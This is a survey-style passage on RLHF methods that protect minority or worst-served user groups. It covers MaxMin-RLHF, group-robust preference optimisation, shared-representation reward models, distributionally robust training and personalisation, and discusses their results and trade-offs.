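### Why one reward model fails a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the worst-group goal to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of post-training that learns from people's preferences. They first show what goes wrong when a single reward model learns from everyone. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons and prefers answer A to answer B with probability $p_u$, the reward model learns the average

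$$p = \sum_u \eta_u \, p_u$$

Suppose ten raters prefer long answers for every one who prefers short ones, and each follows their preference 90% of the time. The reward model learns that people prefer the long answer about 83% of the time. It can't represent two groups that disagree, so it treats the minority's choices as mistakes. RL then makes nearly all the answers long, as it did with formal letters in the earlier example.

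Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the mismatch between this reward model and a group's own preferences is at least proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is and $\eta_u$ is its share. If that share falls from 50% to 5%, this lower bound nearly doubles. A small group whose preferences match everyone else's does not face this mismatch.

To measure the effect, they used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups and trained a reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' data. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted which of two answers a rater would prefer.

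| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 2:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority was already slightly below 50%. A frequency-weighted test would hide this. If real users were also split 10:1, the reward model trained on the 10:1 mixture would average 68.9% accuracy, and the balanced one 67.1%. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the 10:1 model, which was wrong about the minority 58% of the time.

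#### The max-min method

MaxMin-RLHF sorts raters into groups by their choices. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their comparisons, retrains each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned raters, and repeats. At each step of RL, it checks which group's reward is lowest and updates the chatbot to raise that reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were positive and short. A larger test used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

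| Group | Max-min | One reward model, trained at 1:1 | One reward model, trained at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, majority | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First pair, minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair, majority | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second pair, minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair, majority | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third pair, minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

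The majorities lost nothing here. But the max-min models seem to have learned from evenly split raters, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 column, where the minorities' advantage shrinks to between 2 and 8 points. Each test also used only 50 prompts, too few to establish a gap of that size.

Rewards are also hard to compare between groups because the scores aren't on a common scale, a problem Meta also had when it compared rewards between prompts. Adding 5 to every score in one group would leave its reward model's predictions unchanged but could change which group appears to have the lowest reward. A developer could instead measure each group's improvement over a common starting model, but that would prioritize the group that had gained least, which might not be the worst served.

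Work on separate reward signals includes *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which keeps distinct patterns of preference apart during training and reports smaller gaps between groups in a controlled experiment.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh and colleagues train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. They add the group's name to each prompt and shift weight toward the groups with the highest losses.

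They call the method GRPO, but that name usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimisation, an unrelated and widely used RL algorithm. In that algorithm, a "group" is a set of answers to one prompt, and nothing in it protects groups of users. The title *GRPO Beyond English*, mentioned earlier, refers to that algorithm. To avoid confusion, the survey *RLHF* (2025) uses the name GR-DPO for the version of the worst-group method that builds on direct preference optimisation.

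In tests on artificial data, Ramesh and colleagues compared their method, which weights groups by loss, with the simpler approach of giving small groups more weight. Weighting by size came fairly close when two groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but had different preferences, it changed nothing, while weighting by loss still helped the worse-served group.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their robust method on real opinions, using Google's Gemma 2B and survey answers from five countries: 572 examples from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. Averaged over five runs, the method lowered the worst group's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. It gave more weight to groups 2 and 5, which were Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order of the list. In that case, frequency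 weighting would not explain which groups did badly, because Japan had the most data and China, with the least, was one of the better-served countries. The researchers trace the weakness to the base model, which already struggled with those two groups.

The experiment also shows how protecting one minority can exclude another. For each country, the training data treated the most popular survey answer as correct and a random other answer as wrong. Training therefore ignored the views of Nigerians who disagreed with most Nigerians, however much weight it gave Nigeria.

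### When the minority is very small

Training a separate reward model for each group requires enough data from each group. In Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz's *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), max-min training served a minority worse as its share of the data fell. Their alternative trains one layer of the reward model on everyone's comparisons to learn qualities that people value in common, then learns how much each group values each quality.

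The advantage comes from sample size. The bound on a reward model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the bound for a model trained on only those 100 is about ten times as large as the bound for one that can use all 10,000.

The table gives the minority's average scores on two tasks, with higher scores being better. In the first, everyone liked short film reviews, but the minority also wanted them to be positive. In the second, everyone valued correct answers to maths problems, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, question-by-question explanations.

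| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| With perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The shared layer helped most when the minority was smallest, and rare users are usually a small minority. In maths, max-min training did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own. Max-min's maths scores are also erratic, with a lower score at 5% than at 1%, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The shared layer needs groups to have some preferences in common, and the designers of these tasks built some in.

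### Training without group labels

Companies often don't know which group a user belongs to, so some methods protect against the worst plausible change in the data as a whole. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) presents a method for keeping a model working when the prompts it receives differ from those in training. At each step, the method reweights a small batch of examples to make the current error as large as possible, within a limit $\rho$ (unrelated to the $\rho$ in the priority formula), and trains on the reweighted batch.

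With ten examples in a batch, each normally has 10% of the weight. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the worst reweighting moves all the weight from the two lowest-error examples to the highest-error one, which then has 30%. If $\rho$ is 0.9 or more, the highest-error example has all the weight.

That example could come from a speaker of a rare language, but it could also be a mislabelled comparison, spam, or a message from someone trying to provoke a harmful answer and marking down every refusal. The method can't distinguish these cases because they all have high error. The results for a reward model built on Gemma 2B are consistent with this concern. The table shows how accurately the model chose the better of two answers.

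| Strength $\rho$ | Average of four categories | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

At 0.2, the average rose by about as much as the uncertainty between runs. At 0.4 the model lost more than 11 points, and at 1.0 it did worse than guessing. Performance on difficult chat fell at every setting, so even mild robustness helped some kinds of prompt at the expense of others. Robust training was less fragile when Mandal and colleagues trained directly on pairs of answers. Accuracy on data like the training set rose from 60.9% to 64.5% as $\rho$ increased to 1.0, although accuracy on one of two tests with unfamiliar data fell sharply at that setting.

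Defenders of robust training can limit how far the weights move and try to account for bad labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also says that such methods can be too conservative, and applies robustness only to uncertainty about which answer people prefer. It reports that its method performs better with noisy labels than ordinary training or earlier robust methods do. *TPO* (2026) protects against mistaken preferences, changed prompts and changed group weights together. These refinements make noise less damaging, but a developer still has to check whether the examples that gain weight come from people with legitimate needs.

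### Objections to putting the worst group first

#### Who names the groups?

Fifty languages and 100 subjects make 5,000 combinations. If a company spread a million comparisons evenly over them, each would get 200. Adding disability or age would multiply the number of combinations and require the company to store sensitive facts about its users. If the company defines groups only by language, it will overlook the needs of a blind programmer whose language is English.

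Grouping people by their choices avoids the need for labels, and Chakraborty and colleagues' procedure placed every user correctly after four rounds. But they had set the number of groups to two, and the users were simulated by GPT-4 with clear-cut preferences. Real people belong to many groups and provide few comparisons. Setting a floor for each individual would remove the need for groups, but the developer would have to estimate every person's preferences, which is hardest for people who have rarely used the chatbot.

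The developer also chooses what to equalise. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) discusses a text-prediction program that applies the worst-group rule to speakers of African American English. Those speakers might find more accurate predictions helpful, or they might find them stereotyping and insulting, and an accuracy score can't show which.

#### A group that training can't help

Suppose a model's error in Quechua is 52 and post-training can't reduce it below 50, because pretraining included too few Quechua words. Its error in Welsh is 40, and the same effort would halve it. Under a strict worst-group rule, training would keep putting weight on Quechua and never on Welsh.

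One reply is to compare each group's error with the lowest error it could achieve. Quechua is 2 points above its minimum and Welsh is 20 above, so training would focus on Welsh. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar change for uncertainty about the reward model, because "worst-case value is not always the right benchmark". The developer has to estimate each group's minimum, for instance by briefly training a copy of the model on that group alone. This approach also gives up part of the idea of putting the worst-served group first, since Quechua speakers are still the worst served.

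#### What the majority loses

Under maximin, only the lowest score counts, so scores of 60 and 90 for two groups rank no higher than 60 and 70. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by first finding the results that are best for the worst-off person, then choosing one with the highest total.

Protecting the worst-served people can still lower the average benefit. Researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between chatbot answers and calculated how different rules would affect each person. Under both ordinary RLHF and a rule that maximised total benefit, some people ended up worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum benefit removed these losses but lowered the average, and higher minimums lowered it more. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people. The calculation reduced each person's preferences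 to 15 features, so the general pattern is more reliable than the estimated size of the trade-off. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their own worst-group goal may be too conservative and offer a setting that combines it with average performance.

Putting the worst-served group first sometimes conflicts little with maximising total benefit. Ding and colleagues could buy human judgments for only 20% of the comparisons in a dataset of simulated people, and used an AI model's predictions for the rest. Choosing the judgments that would correct the most error overall, with no priority for anyone, raised data quality for the worst-represented tenth of people from 77.1 to 87.5 in one collection. Giving strong priority to the worst represented added at most 0.3 points in any of the four main collections. The worst-represented people's data contained the most errors to fix, so maximising total benefit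 already favoured them. The two goals lead to different choices when the worst served are also the hardest to help.

#### Would it work in a large chatbot?

The chatbots in these preference-training experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and programs generated most of the preferences. A larger model may satisfy both groups where a small one can satisfy only one. Worst-group training would then harm the majority less, but it would also be less necessary.

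Giving a group priority in the data may also have little effect on the finished model. When Ding and colleagues gave one tenth of people double weight, that group received more than a third of the human judgments, and its data quality rose by 9 to 10 points. Yet when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model under four different sets of priorities, each measure of how well it predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. A better method of choosing which judgments to collect gained at least 0.37 points. In the 12-run test of adaptive mixing described earlier, giving more weight to the weakest subject also had no clearly detectable benefit. Neither experiment included a very rare group, which might gain more.

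### Leaving the shared model alone

Worst-group training still produces one model for everyone, but a chatbot with information about the user can give each group what it wants. Personalisation can therefore remove many conflicts over length, tone and format without choosing which group loses out.

The simplest form is a stored note that goes into every prompt, such as "I use a screen reader, so please avoid tables". It helps only if the model follows it, and the earlier tests of unusual formatting suggest that models differ widely in this. Training can make models better at using such notes. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the model received a profile of each simulated person. With human judgments for a fifth of the comparisons, it achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement it would have achieved with judgments for all of them, and this held for people who had supplied no judgments.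 That is encouraging for users with little history, although the profiles were complete and a real newcomer's would be nearly empty.

Other methods adapt to groups. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, in which several language models work together, and Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group from a few examples when the model is used. The second method avoids the expense of maintaining a separate model for each population. Both still require someone to recognise which group's preferences apply.

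Personalisation can't supply a missing skill. For example, noting that a user speaks Wolof doesn't teach the model Wolof. A developer can instead train a specialised version, often with LoRA, the added-parameter technique mentioned earlier. This doesn't affect people who use the general model, and if a specialised model loses unrelated skills, the harm is smaller when its users can switch back to the general one. *CapTrack*'s legal model became much less robust across languages, so it would be a poor replacement for a general chatbot but might be a good addition to one.

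Language communities and regional developers can do this themselves when a company publishes its model's weights. The 2025 *Sunflower* models for Uganda are the best example so far. Local developers can also decide what counts as a good answer, which an outside company may misjudge. But they have to raise the money and repeat the work as general models improve. Given how fast Claude has improved in Yoruba, a specialised model could lose its advantage within months. Leaving the work to communities also makes the worst-served people pay for better service, which is hard to reconcile with giving them priority.

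A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares these options with worst-group training for the same users. A useful study could have Luganda speakers put their own questions to four systems: a general model, the same model with a personal profile, a version trained with priority on the worst-served group, and a local model. The speakers would judge the answers without knowing which system wrote them.
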